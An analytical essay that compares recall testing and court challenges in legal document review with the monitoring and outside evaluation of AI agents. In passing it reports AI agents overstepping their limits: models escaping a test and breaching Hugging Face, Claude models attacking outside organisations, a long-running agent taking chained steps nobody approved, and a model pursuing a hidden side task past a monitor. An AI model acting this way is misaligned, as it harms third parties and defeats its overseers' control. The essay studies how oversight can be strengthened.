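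Tests may also cover only part of the process. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitor flags synthetic attacks (transcripts that testers construct to contain harmful actions), but not how often those transcripts pass the later filters and reach a person. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic had to clarify that one round of adversarial testing had covered a key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system.

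Losses at each stage compound, as they do in document review. If the wholesaler's monitor reads 95% of cases and flags 90% of the frauds in them, a filter passes on 80% of those flags, and the accounts manager acts on 90% of the flags that arrive, the three together stop only 62% of frauds.

Some published results don't measure how much the monitor missed. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, its GPT-6 Astra model received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as an earlier model, Sol. The newer model may well behave better, but the monitor could also be missing more of Astra's misbehavior, and the number of flags alone isn't enough to tell which.

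### Errors that begin several steps earlier

An agent's actions depend on each other, whereas each document in a review is responsive or not regardless of the others. Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery*, studied an agent that does legal review, so their results are relevant to both document review and agent oversight. The agent searched for documents, decided which were privileged and built later steps on those decisions. On average, it made its first mistake at step 3.2 of a 7.8-step task.

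The study is a simulation with 5,000 synthetic documents and an agent built on GPT-4o, now an old model. Working alone, the agent wrongly cleared 8.3% of privileged documents for release. The researchers could send a document to an attorney when the agent's answers were inconsistent across ten attempts. Sending 23.7% of documents this way cut the error rate to 3.2%. Sinha and colleagues describe that as comparable to full attorney review, but the attorneys wrongly cleared only 0.4%, an eighth of that rate. The two attorneys who labeled the collection may also have disagreed, and the researchers don't report how often.

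*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a related problem with real agents at OpenAI. The company paused internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model sometimes took steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI then built a monitor that reads the whole sequence of steps and can pause the session. It tested the monitor by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more", and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity, but it gave no numbers. It also notes that a replayed agent may not misbehave in the same way again.

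These dependencies make it unclear what recall should count. Suppose the agent wrongly changes one supplier's bank details and then makes 30 payments to the new account, and the monitor flags only the last payment. Recall is 3% if the wholesaler counts harmful actions (one of 31), but 100% if it counts incidents, even though 29 payments went out before the flag. The wholesaler should count incidents, and should treat one as caught only if the flag came in time to prevent most of the loss.

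### Disagreement and change

Reviewers of agent logs have to decide what counts as harm, and they can change their minds. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased and their behavior reckless. Its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant.

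One of the misses that OpenAI called low-severity was a command that would have shut down every process the agent was allowed to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it ran, so the rating fits what happened, but someone who judges severity by what the agent tried to do might disagree with it.

Disagreement between reviewers distorts the recall estimate more when harm is rare. Suppose a reviewer reads 10,000 of the unflagged actions in the million-action example and wrongly calls one harmless action in 1,000 harmful. They will report about ten misses, probably none of them real. Scaled up, that implies about 1,000 misses and a recall of 8%, when the monitor's actual recall is 90%. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent miss without knowing the first reviewer's decision. The second reviewer should also reread some of the actions the first called harmless, because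 rechecking only the apparent misses can only raise the estimated recall.

Lawyers measure recall on a fixed collection of documents, but an agent's tasks, tools and underlying model may all change the week after a test. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes experiments in which one model did an assigned task while also pursuing another, and a different model tried to notice. Detection accuracy depended on the two models' relative capabilities. A monitor that did well against last year's agent may therefore do worse against this year's, even if the monitor hasn't changed.

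The wholesaler can watch for this by planting forgeries continuously. If it plants 30 a week, a monitor with 90% recall will catch about 27. It would catch 21 or fewer by chance only about once in 500 weeks, so if that happens, the wholesaler should lower the agent's payment limit while it finds out what changed. It will also have to write new forgeries from time to time, because the old ones may no longer resemble what fraudsters send.

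### What a threshold would have to state

Anthropic's July search found three of the four known incidents, which meets the lawyers' usual target of 75%. The incident it missed involved a model breaking into other organizations' computers.

A percentage also treats all harm as equal. If the 90 harmful actions that the wholesaler's monitor caught were underpayments of $5, and the ten it missed were frauds of $4,200, then recall is 90% by count and about 1% by money. The wholesaler needs a separate threshold for each kind of harm it cares about, and each has to specify much more than a percentage. For forged bank details it might look like this:

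| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| The harm | A payment of over $500 to an account the supplier didn't authorize |
| What counts as one incident | The forged request and every payment that follows from it |
| What activity it covers | Every agent and inbox, with anything the monitor doesn't read counted as missed |
| What counts as a catch | The accounts manager stops the first payment |
| The rate required | At least 90%, with 95% confidence |
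| Where the test cases come from | Forgeries by two outsiders, checked against every real fraud of the past year |
| The false alarms allowed | No more than 40 a day |
| When the result expires | After three months, or when the model, monitor, tools or instructions change |

Several of these lines are based on figures that GovAI wants developers to publish: the share of activity they monitor, the share of synthetic attacks that reach a human reviewer, the share of those that the reviewer escalates, and the delay before detection. GovAI also asks developers to make the synthetic attacks resemble real ones, because the rates mean little otherwise.

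The wholesaler could meet the 90% requirement by stopping all of 29 planted forgeries, or all but one of 46. Showing 99% would take 299 forgeries with no failures, and 99.9% would take 2,995. The wholesaler should choose the number of forgeries before it starts, for the same reason that lawyers shouldn't keep testing until they pass.

For some harms, even 99.9% is too low. If one bad payment could bankrupt the wholesaler, the agent shouldn't be able to make that payment without a clerk's approval, however well the monitor does in tests.

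## Challenging a machine review in court

An operator that sets its own threshold for a monitor can also decide whether the monitor has met it. A producing party in a lawsuit doesn't get to make the final decision about its search, because the requesting party can complain to a judge. How much the requesting party has to prove depends on when it complains and what it asks the judge to do.

### The stages of a challenge

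| When | What the requesting party can ask for | What it has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Before the search | Different terms in the review protocol | A reason to depart from the producing party's plan |
| During the review | A sample of the reviewers' decisions | Signs that the labeling may be wrong |
| After documents arrive | Details of how the other side searched | A specific gap in what it received |
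| When talks fail | An order to produce more or search again | That the search was inadequate |
| After a party disobeys an order | Sanctions | The disobedience |

If the parties can't agree on a protocol, each can submit a draft and ask the judge to settle the differences. Uber and the passengers suing it over sexual assaults did so, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California resolved their disputes in *Pretrial Order No. 9* (2024). An objection costs least at this stage because nobody has paid for a review yet, but the requesting party also has the least evidence to support one.

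The Sedona Principles discourage judges from restricting a search in advance. In *“Transparency,” “Discovery-on-Discovery” Type Disclosures, and Party-Opponent Validation in eDiscovery*, Weiner and Backhouse (2019), two lawyers at the employment law firm Littler Mendelson, quote the official commentary on the principles. The commentary compares such restrictions to prior restraint, or censoring speech before publication, because both aim to prevent "an anticipated, but uncertain, future harm". The comparison is imperfect because a newspaper's libel is public, so the victim can sue afterwards, whereas a party that wrongly leaves out an email may leave no trace of it.

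During the review, a requesting party may get a sample, as the FTC did from Uber. Once the production arrives, it can look for missing documents. The judge in *Winfield* wrote in 2017 that she wouldn't allow discovery about an internal review without good cause, such as gross negligence or a failure to produce specific documents that probably exist.

A code name can expose that kind of gap. In *Updateme Inc. v. Axel Springer SE*, in the same California district, the defendants hadn't reviewed documents containing the word "Ajax", and Updateme asked the court to give them two weeks to review those documents. The defendants replied that Ajax was their name for the legal dispute, not for Updateme, and that a sample of the documents confirmed this. They didn't say how large the sample was or whether they had drawn it at random. Updateme could name the documents it wanted, but it had to dispute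 the defendants' sample without being able to examine it.

If the parties can't settle a dispute like this, the requesting party can ask for an order under Rule 37. The side that loses the motion normally pays the winner's reasonable expenses, including lawyers' fees, unless its position was substantially justified. The producing party usually pays for its own search and any repeat search the judge orders.

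A party that disobeys a court order can lose the whole case. Sidley (2022) describes a Massachusetts federal court that entered a default judgment against defendants who had withheld Slack messages and Google files despite several orders, and had repeatedly certified that they had produced everything relevant. The judge was punishing defiance and false assurances. A party that searched honestly but missed many relevant documents would more likely have to search again.

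### What the lawyer's signature certifies

Under Rule 26(g), at least one lawyer for the producing party must sign each discovery response "in the attorney's own name". By signing, the lawyer certifies that, to the best of their knowledge after a reasonable inquiry, the response follows the rules, has no improper purpose and is not unreasonable or unduly burdensome for the case. Discovery requests need the same signature, so a lawyer who demands every file in a company also certifies that the demand isn't excessive.

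The *Da Silva Moore* plaintiffs argued that approving predictive coding gave MSL's lawyers "unlawful 'cover'" for their duty to certify, by signing, that the production was "complete" and "correct". Peck (2012) answered in his *Da Silva Moore* opinion that those words apply only to initial disclosures, in which each party lists the evidence it may use for its own side. A party can reasonably promise that such a list is complete, and it usually can't use anything it left off. For documents the opponent requests, the rule limits the duty to what is proportionate.

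Even Weiner and Backhouse, who argue for producing parties, make this mistake when they write at one point that a lawyer must certify a response as "complete, correct and consistent with the Rules". Their wording would impose a burden that Peck had said the rule doesn't impose.

The signature gives one identifiable person a reason to ask whether the search worked. A company may be content for a damaging email to stay hidden, but its lawyer gains much less from that and risks a personal penalty. A judge who finds that a false certification was unjustified must sanction the signer, the client or both. The lawyer may also have to appear before the same judge in other cases, and can't blame a junior reviewer or the software.

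But a lawyer certifies only what they know after a reasonable inquiry, and the rule doesn't specify how much checking is reasonable. A lawyer who never samples the null set, the documents the review excluded, won't know of any bad result there. ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR workflow as TAR* argues that when software makes most of the decisions, the inquiry has to consist of how the lawyers wrote the prompt, sampled the results and recorded their checks. Law360's *Discovery Ruling Shows How Extant Rules Mesh With AI Tools*, by WilmerHale lawyers, considers it enough to negotiate defensible search terms and apply TAR to the documents that match. That seems too lenient if nobody then checks what the two steps excluded.

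DLA Piper (2026) tells clients that elusion, precision and recall still matter to a defensible review even when an opponent can't compel a party to disclose them. A producing party that follows this advice will have a recall estimate on file, the kind of information the plaintiffs in *Schulte v. LinkedIn* wanted.

### Schulte v. LinkedIn

Three LinkedIn Premium subscribers sued the company in January 2022, alleging that it monopolized professional social networking and overcharged them. A proposed settlement failed to win preliminary approval in 2025, so the parties went back to gathering evidence.

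An order the parties negotiated in 2023 governed their searches and required a party to disclose whether it intended to use TAR to filter out non-responsive documents. According to ACEDS, the parties weren't thinking about AI review when they wrote the order, and they never tried to amend it.

On May 15, 2026, LinkedIn gave the plaintiffs its 25 search strings and told them it would run Relativity aiR on the documents that matched. Eight days later the plaintiffs asked for more information. LinkedIn answered that aiR would make the final decisions and that people would check samples from each category.

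The plaintiffs asked the court to forbid the keyword step, require LinkedIn to run aiR on all the files of the 19 employees whose documents it was searching, and order it to disclose its elusion estimates, error rate and number of human reviewers. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused all three requests in a 12-page order signed on June 30.

Beeler held that narrowing a collection with keywords before a machine review is reasonable and proportionate. The plaintiffs objected to the practice in general and never argued that any of the 25 search strings was too narrow. If they had shown that, she wrote, their concern "might be warranted". She gave the parties 21 days to discuss the strings and let the plaintiffs return to court if they couldn't agree. ComplexDiscovery had found no sign of a further order by early August.

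She also thought searching everything would cost too much. Two employees' files alone came to about 800 gigabytes, so searching all 19 employees' files would have meant processing, storing and reviewing several terabytes.

Beeler denied the plaintiffs' request for the figures because LinkedIn had already disclosed more than the 2023 order required and because they were seeking discovery on discovery. Courts disfavor such requests because they rarely bear on the merits of a case and are rarely proportionate. Quoting *Taylor v. Google*, a 2024 decision from the same district, she required a "specific deficiency" in LinkedIn's production and ruled that "mere speculation" wasn't enough. The only deficiency the plaintiffs had alleged was that aiR would review just 204,444 documents. eDiscovery Today's *Discovery on Discovery Over Defendant’s Use of Relativity aiR Denied* (2026) reproduces much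 of her reasoning.

Peck, a retired judge now at DLA Piper, wrote with his colleague Reema Holz that *Schulte* was the first federal ruling to accept the use of generative AI to make final decisions on responsiveness. But Berman and colleagues note that neither the plaintiffs nor the court questioned whether aiR could make those decisions. *Schulte* therefore offers little to answer a party that objects to this use in another case.

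### The keyword ruling

Beeler relied on the earlier Biomet ruling and *Livingston v. City of Chicago*, a 2020 decision from a federal court in Illinois, both of which allowed keyword searches before TAR. Biomet is an unreliable model because its keywords probably missed about 40% of the responsive documents. The judge's acceptance of that sequence doesn't show that it finds enough of them.

In July 2015, Peck wrote in *Rio Tinto* that using keywords before TAR "should not occur in a perfect world", though he had allowed it because the parties' protocol did. Beeler had no such agreement on keywords to enforce, but she had evidence of what the alternative would cost, and the plaintiffs had offered no opposing evidence.

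The plaintiffs might have done better with a smaller request, such as asking LinkedIn to have someone read a random sample of 2,400 documents that matched none of the search strings. LinkedIn would still have had to process enough of the files to draw the sample, but it wouldn't have had to run aiR on several terabytes. If 5% of the sample had turned out to be responsive, the plaintiffs could have shown the specific deficiency that Beeler wanted.

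### Proving a gap without the data

Requiring a specific deficiency is a problem because the producing party usually holds the evidence of one. Suppose aiR marks 40,000 of LinkedIn's 204,444 documents responsive and is right about 30,000 of them. The plaintiffs would receive the same documents whether the excluded set contained another 1,600 responsive ones, for a recall of 95%, or another 10,000, for a recall of 75%.

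LinkedIn could tell the two cases apart by reading a random sample of 1,500 excluded documents. It would find about 15 responsive documents in the first case and 91 in the second. At the $5 a document that MSL estimated for its review, the sample would cost $7,500 to read.

Producing parties most often answer this complaint by citing cost. Holland & Knight (2026) writes that generative AI "has not made discovery free" and that opponents sometimes treat it as if it had. Although cost is a good reason not to make LinkedIn search several terabytes, it only weakly supports withholding an elusion estimate. LinkedIn had already said that people were checking samples of the excluded documents, so it would have most of the data for the estimate anyway.

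Disclosing a number can still be expensive if the parties then argue about it. Weiner and Backhouse quote Judge James Francis, who wrote in 2013 that a colleague had spent two full days of hearings on a search method. The parties settled only after many more conferences. An elusion estimate can lead to questions about who drew the sample, who labeled it and how they understood the requests, and LinkedIn would have had to pay lawyers to answer them.

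A requesting party can also abuse the process. Because it doesn't pay for the other side's search, it can make demands simply to raise the opponent's costs and encourage a settlement. Weiner and Backhouse warn of opponents "weaponizing" discovery, especially where one side has nearly all the documents. This risk grows with the size of the demand, and is small for a request for three existing numbers.

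Beeler's defenders can also point to other ways of finding gaps. A requesting party can compare the production with documents from other sources, look for missing replies in an email chain, or notice that an important employee hardly appears. It can also question people under oath. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reports that a judge in the LinkedIn case rejected the company's attempt to stop the plaintiffs from questioning senior executives. In *Da Silva Moore*, Peck was surprised at how rarely lawyers ask their own clients what they know about the opponent's files.

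That advice suits some plaintiffs better than others. The women suing MSL had worked there and knew who wrote to whom, while LinkedIn's subscribers have never seen the company's internal email. The subscribers' best outside source may be LinkedIn's would-be rivals, which could hold their own copies of messages about access to its data but wouldn't have messages that only LinkedIn employees exchanged.

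Even evidence about particular people may not be enough. LinkedIn hadn't preserved the files of an executive who left in 2021, and the plaintiffs wanted to fill the gap with the files of an in-house lawyer who had negotiated the same agreements. In the same order, Beeler called the gap "speculative". LinkedIn was already producing documents from five other people who handled those relationships, including two of the executive's supervisors, and most of the lawyer's internal messages would probably be privileged. Her conclusion is reasonable, but it means a requesting party may have to show both that files are missing and that no other source covers their contents.

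The last answer is that the plaintiffs should have negotiated for the figures. Around the time of Beeler's ruling, another judge in the same district approved the *Cerebras* protocol, in which the parties agreed to share almost all the figures the LinkedIn plaintiffs wanted. WilmerHale advises parties that want such information to put detailed disclosure terms in the protocol before discovery begins.

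This is good advice for the next case, but bargaining works best when both sides have something to trade. Two companies suing each other may both have large collections to search, and each may agree to be open about its search in return for the same from the other. The subscribers have few documents that LinkedIn needs. They could ask a judge to impose terms, but in *Gordon v. Kaleida Health* (2013), a New York court refused to impose a predictive coding protocol because the principle that parties ought to cooperate was not reason enough.

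Prosecutors have more leverage than civil plaintiffs because a company under investigation may agree to their demands to get credit for cooperating. According to Holland & Knight, prosecutors often demand details of a company's TAR protocol and sometimes insist that the company run generative AI before applying search terms. The LinkedIn plaintiffs asked a judge for much the same thing and didn't get it.

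Beeler's test seems too strict for requests that are easy to meet, though it makes sense for burdensome ones. Under the rules, judges are already supposed to weigh the burden of a request against its likely benefit, so a party asking for an existing elusion estimate should need less evidence than one asking for a second search. Hixson's order in *FTC v. Uber*, two days later, fits that approach better. He had only ambiguous evidence of a problem, but producing 300 documents took little work.

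### Judges who allowed more

The sexual-assault litigation against Uber produced two more generous rulings, one for each side. In January 2024, Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros ordered Uber to provide information about roughly 15,700 people whom it had told to preserve documents, and about where it kept its data. Sidley explains that she relied partly on the district's own checklist for early discussions between the parties. The order came at the outset, so the passengers could hardly have pointed to gaps in a production.

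In June 2025 Uber was the requesting party. The court had ordered certain passengers to hand over information about their social media accounts and posts, and it let Uber audit their lawyers' decisions about what was responsive. Uber could read samples of the passengers' social media activity, see which items the lawyers had marked responsive, and negotiate over any it disputed. Favro's *2026 eDiscovery Guidance from 2025 Cases* reports that the court acknowledged this departed from traditional practice, in which the producing party makes these decisions alone.

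The court reasoned that the responsiveness of social media "may sometimes be a subjective question". The same is true of email, as the Verizon reviewers' disagreements showed. If subjectivity justifies an audit of a passenger's posts, it would justify one in nearly any large document review, including LinkedIn's.

The ruling also shows that audits don't always help the weaker party. It let a large company read private posts by people who had accused its drivers of assault, including some posts that the accusers' lawyers considered irrelevant. A fair audit needs limits on what the auditor can see and do, and individuals may need more protection than companies.

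### The case against the Broiler Chicken terms

Weiner and Backhouse wrote their article to stop judges from treating the *Broiler Chicken* protocol, with its disclosures and blind sampling, as a general standard. They point out that "transparency" doesn't appear in the federal rules. The rules require parties to discuss discovery and lawyers to sign responses, but don't require parties to prove that their searches worked. An official note to Rule 1 mentions cooperation but adds that it creates no new source of sanctions.

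They are right about the text of the rules, and also that the chicken producers' case was unusual, because the market at issue was allegedly worth more than $30 billion a year and the parties had negotiated many of the terms. A small employment case couldn't support the same process.

Their claim that the protocol lets "your adversary" decide when a review is complete is overstated, because the special master settles any disagreement. Their argument that discovery disputes are killing jury trials is even weaker. They cite a 53% fall in federal jury trials since 2000, but that figure includes criminal trials, to which the civil discovery rules don't apply.

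Weiner and Backhouse also suggest that the requesting party should have to make specific requests, and that it shouldn't be able to seek sanctions or further production over anything the producing party did in line with the protocol. Requiring specific requests is sensible, since Uber and the FTC might have argued less over narrower ones. Limiting later challenges would reward a producing party for openness, which the current rules mostly fail to do. But that limit would be safe only if the protocol included a real test of recall, because otherwise a party could follow every step, miss half the documents and be immune from challenge.

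### A neutral expert

A judge can avoid some of the dispute over access by appointing someone who works for neither side. Peck did this in *Rio Tinto* in July 2015 by making Maura Grossman special master for disagreements about TAR. The two mining companies had agreed to disclose nearly everything about their searches, yet they were still arguing months later. Favro, who wrote about the case at the time, took it as evidence that disclosure causes disputes. Disclosure may also have exposed disputes that would otherwise have stayed hidden.

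Vale asked for the appointment, and Rio Tinto objected that it came too late and would reopen settled issues. Peck, who had been suggesting it since January, replied "better late than never". He told the parties that Grossman would judge, as he did, whether a search was reasonable and proportionate, and wouldn't hold them to the practices she might use at her own firm.

Peck's order gave her authority over the process. She could talk to him privately, but she needed everyone's consent to talk privately to either party about anything except scheduling. She had to keep a record of what the parties sent her. The parties had ten days to object to her decisions, and Peck would overturn her procedural rulings only if they were clearly wrong.

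Grossman charged $850 an hour, so 20 hours of her time would have cost $17,000. Vale proposed that whichever side raised an issue should pay for it. Peck rejected that and kept his earlier condition that a party agreeing to the appointment must also agree to pay, though he could reallocate the cost later. Vale's plan would have discouraged complaints, a bad incentive when the requesting party already struggles to detect problems.

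A neutral expert could read a sample of the rejected documents and report what it contains without giving the opponent any irrelevant or privileged ones. That would have answered much of LinkedIn's objection to an audit. But Peck appointed Grossman only to resolve disputes, so one of the companies had to notice a problem first. If a judge wants an expert to find problems that neither side has noticed, the order has to tell the expert to look for them.

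Experts in a small field are also likely to know the people they judge. One of Vale's lawyers had spoken with Grossman three times about TAR, and Peck had sat on panels with her and relied on her research. He found nothing improper in these contacts, and Rio Tinto accepted that she was qualified. Her published views on keyword culling went against Vale's position.

### What successful challengers had

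Reported rulings are a poor guide to how often challenges succeed, because parties settle many disputes without a ruling and lawyers write mostly about unusual cases. But a few rulings show what kinds of argument judges have accepted.

| Case | What the challenger relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Biomet, April 2013 | General research on keyword searches | No new search |
| *Winfield*, 2017 | Objections to how the city labeled documents | A sample of 300, but no details of the software's rankings |
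| *Entrata v. Yardi*, 2018 | No specific examples of missing documents | No details of the TAR process |
| *In re Uber*, 2025 | The subjectivity of decisions about social media | An audit by sample |
| *Schulte*, 2026 | The size of the collection | No figures |
| *FTC v. Uber*, 2026 | A low rate of responsive documents | A sample of 300, but no higher recall target |

The challengers who succeeded got to inspect samples, but none of these rulings ordered a party to redo its search. Challenges based on general distrust of a method failed each time. *In re Uber* is the only one of these rulings that did not require specific evidence, perhaps because the court was setting terms for a production it had just ordered.

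A complete count of rulings would still leave out cases where the requesting party never suspected that the search had missed anything. If a search misses a few hundred important emails but leaves no broken email chains or unexplained code names, the requesting party may never challenge it.

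## Giving outsiders the power to challenge an agent's operator

To challenge machine review, an opponent needed a stake in the case, some knowledge of the facts, money to litigate, and a judge who could compel answers and punish disobedience. The women who sued MSL in *Da Silva Moore* had all of these.

Someone who wants to challenge the operator or developer of an AI agent usually has only some of these.

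| Possible challenger | Stake | Knowledge of the facts | Money | Power to compel | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A public duty | What it can demand | Public budget | Yes, within its law | Fines, bans |
| Paid outside evaluator | Fee and reputation | What the company provides | Often the company's | None | A bad report, if it can publish |
| Evaluator inside the company | Fee and reputation | A great deal | Often the company's | Only by contract | Public criticism |
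| Injured person who sues | Their own loss | Often little at first | Often little | Through a judge | Damages |
| Customer | Its own business | How the agent behaves for it | Varies | Only by contract | Leaving |
| Rival | Sales it could win | Technical skill, few facts | Plenty | None unless it sues | Bad publicity |

### What a regulator can demand

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and other information. If those aren't enough, it can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, with access to the source code if necessary, and appoint independent experts to help. Under Article 93 it can tell a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is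 higher.

The LinkedIn subscribers had to identify a "specific deficiency" before a judge would let them see anything, whereas the Commission only has to state the purpose and legal basis of its request and specify what it wants.

The European Commission has started to use these powers. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic's Claude models had also attacked outside organizations during tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the Commission's AI Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient, then asked for information on matters such as security, outside evaluation and monitoring. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal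 investigations could open in December or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

The companies may have a good defense. Article 2 of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' agents got out during tests. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but Stanciuc notes that legal experts doubt the Act covers such failures. If they are right, the Commission has strong powers over a model already in public use but very weak ones over a more capable model still in testing.

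These powers also cover only the companies that develop models. The wholesaler just uses one, so a supplier who thinks the agent is underpaying invoices can't get the AI Office to evaluate the wholesaler's monitor this way.

### Amodei's plan and Sacks's objection

The United States has no comparable federal law. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive outlined one in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The law would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and the pace of frontier development.

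Under the proposals described in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026), a developer would have to assess the risks each time it started building a new model or used one internally. A federal agency or a government-licensed private auditor would check its work. Auditors would also stage cyberattacks to test whether the model could be stolen. The government would block models that "reach certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security".

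That last power goes further than anything a judge did to a producing party. The Sedona Principles discourage courts from restricting even a document search in advance, because the harm is uncertain. Amodei answers that a voluntary system won't bind everyone. The leading developers signed an accord at the White House on September 29, but *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes it as a promise to "self-police" and reports that no new laws have followed.

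David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. He argues that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", especially if they sell a single family of models. He says the plan fails completely for "the long tail of small custom models proliferating in the enterprise".

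Sacks is right about fixed costs. A $2 million audit would cost a developer with $20 billion in sales 0.01% of its revenue, but it would take two-thirds of the cash of a startup with $3 million in the bank. Lawmakers can exempt small companies, though, as California did when it applied the heaviest duties in SB 53 only to developers with revenue above $500 million. But an exemption also leaves small models unchecked, and VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates worry about those too, since people can download them and customize them in ways that leave few guardrails.

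Suspicion of Anthropic's motives is reasonable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should police itself and notes that Anthropic is ahead in the race it wants to slow down. But whether outside testing works doesn't depend on Amodei's motives. If anything, people who distrust Anthropic have more reason to want a government agency to inspect it. A much stricter proposal, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, would permanently ban superintelligent AI and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry, according to Barrett (2026) in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

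*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather rely on product liability than on an approval system. Amodei wants both. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that complying with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. That seems right, for the same reason that following a review protocol shouldn't protect a party whose search missed half the documents.

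### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Developers have begun to give some outside evaluators access voluntarily. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a team from METR, the testing nonprofit, access similar to an employee's. The Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (Syzov, 2026) describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories such as customer data and model designs. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

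METR published two assessments of Anthropic on November 5 that both supporters and critics can cite. Anthropic had a broader right to redact any non-public information from these assessments, but METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed one of the company's early warning thresholds. METR was therefore willing to disagree with Anthropic in public. But its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster.

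In a lawsuit, a judge can read a disputed document privately and decide whether the other side should see it. METR can complain about a redaction, but the arrangement has no judge to rule on the complaint.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had already answered "No" in September. He argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. He also quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. METR's public disagreement with Anthropic is evidence against the idea that these ties would keep it quiet, but not against his point about authority. Anthropic and Amodei compare embedded evaluators to the inspectors whom bank regulators station inside the largest banks, but a bank can't remove its inspectors.

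OpenAI's case shows how weak a voluntary promise can be. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, matched Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers them good choices but finds that the arrangement falls short of what Altman had promised. If a producing party in litigation agrees to a protocol and then delivers less, it can expect a motion to compel, whereas OpenAI can expect little beyond public criticism.

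### Who pays the checker

Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings. Evaluators may also hold back criticism of a company that chose them and could replace them. An experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat measured the effect of this kind of dependence.

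Gujarat required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The rules required auditors to be certified, limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant, and allowed the regulator to remove auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, less than a proper audit cost at most plants, so some auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

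Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change the system for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants. They made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
- Technicians from an independent agency made unannounced visits to re-measure the same pollutants at the same places. Each reading had a 20% chance of a re-check.
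- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the re-checks.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The changes cut false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors who worked in both halves of the experiment at once reported more honestly at the plants under the new system, so the improvement didn't come simply from using better auditors. Average pollution at those plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts.

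Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, although they have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also caution that other industries may respond differently. The re-checks probably matter a lot, because they make cheating risky for an auditor who files many reports. If an auditor fakes readings at ten plants, and each has an independent 20% chance of being re-checked, the chance that at least one is re-checked is 89% (1 − 0.8^10).

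Anthropic chose both METR and the consulting firm Accenture. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic writes that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years, and concedes that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation. Accenture may do honest work, but in Gujarat many auditors whose clients picked and paid them did not. The government license for auditors that Amodei suggests wouldn't solve this alone, because Gujarat's auditors already had certificates.

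A closer copy of the experiment would have developers pay into a fund that a regulator controls. The regulator would assign evaluators at random, pay them a fixed fee, and have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests without warning. Random assignment would accomplish less than in Gujarat, though, because very few organizations can evaluate the most capable models. Evaluators would also still want to stay on good terms with the whole industry.

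Re-checks work better for measurements than for evidence that has to be interpreted. A second team can plant the same 100 forgeries and count how many the monitor catches, much as the technicians could measure the same chimney again. But METR writes that much of the redacted evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations. If two evaluators interpret such evidence differently, a regulator can't tell from the disagreement alone which one was biased.

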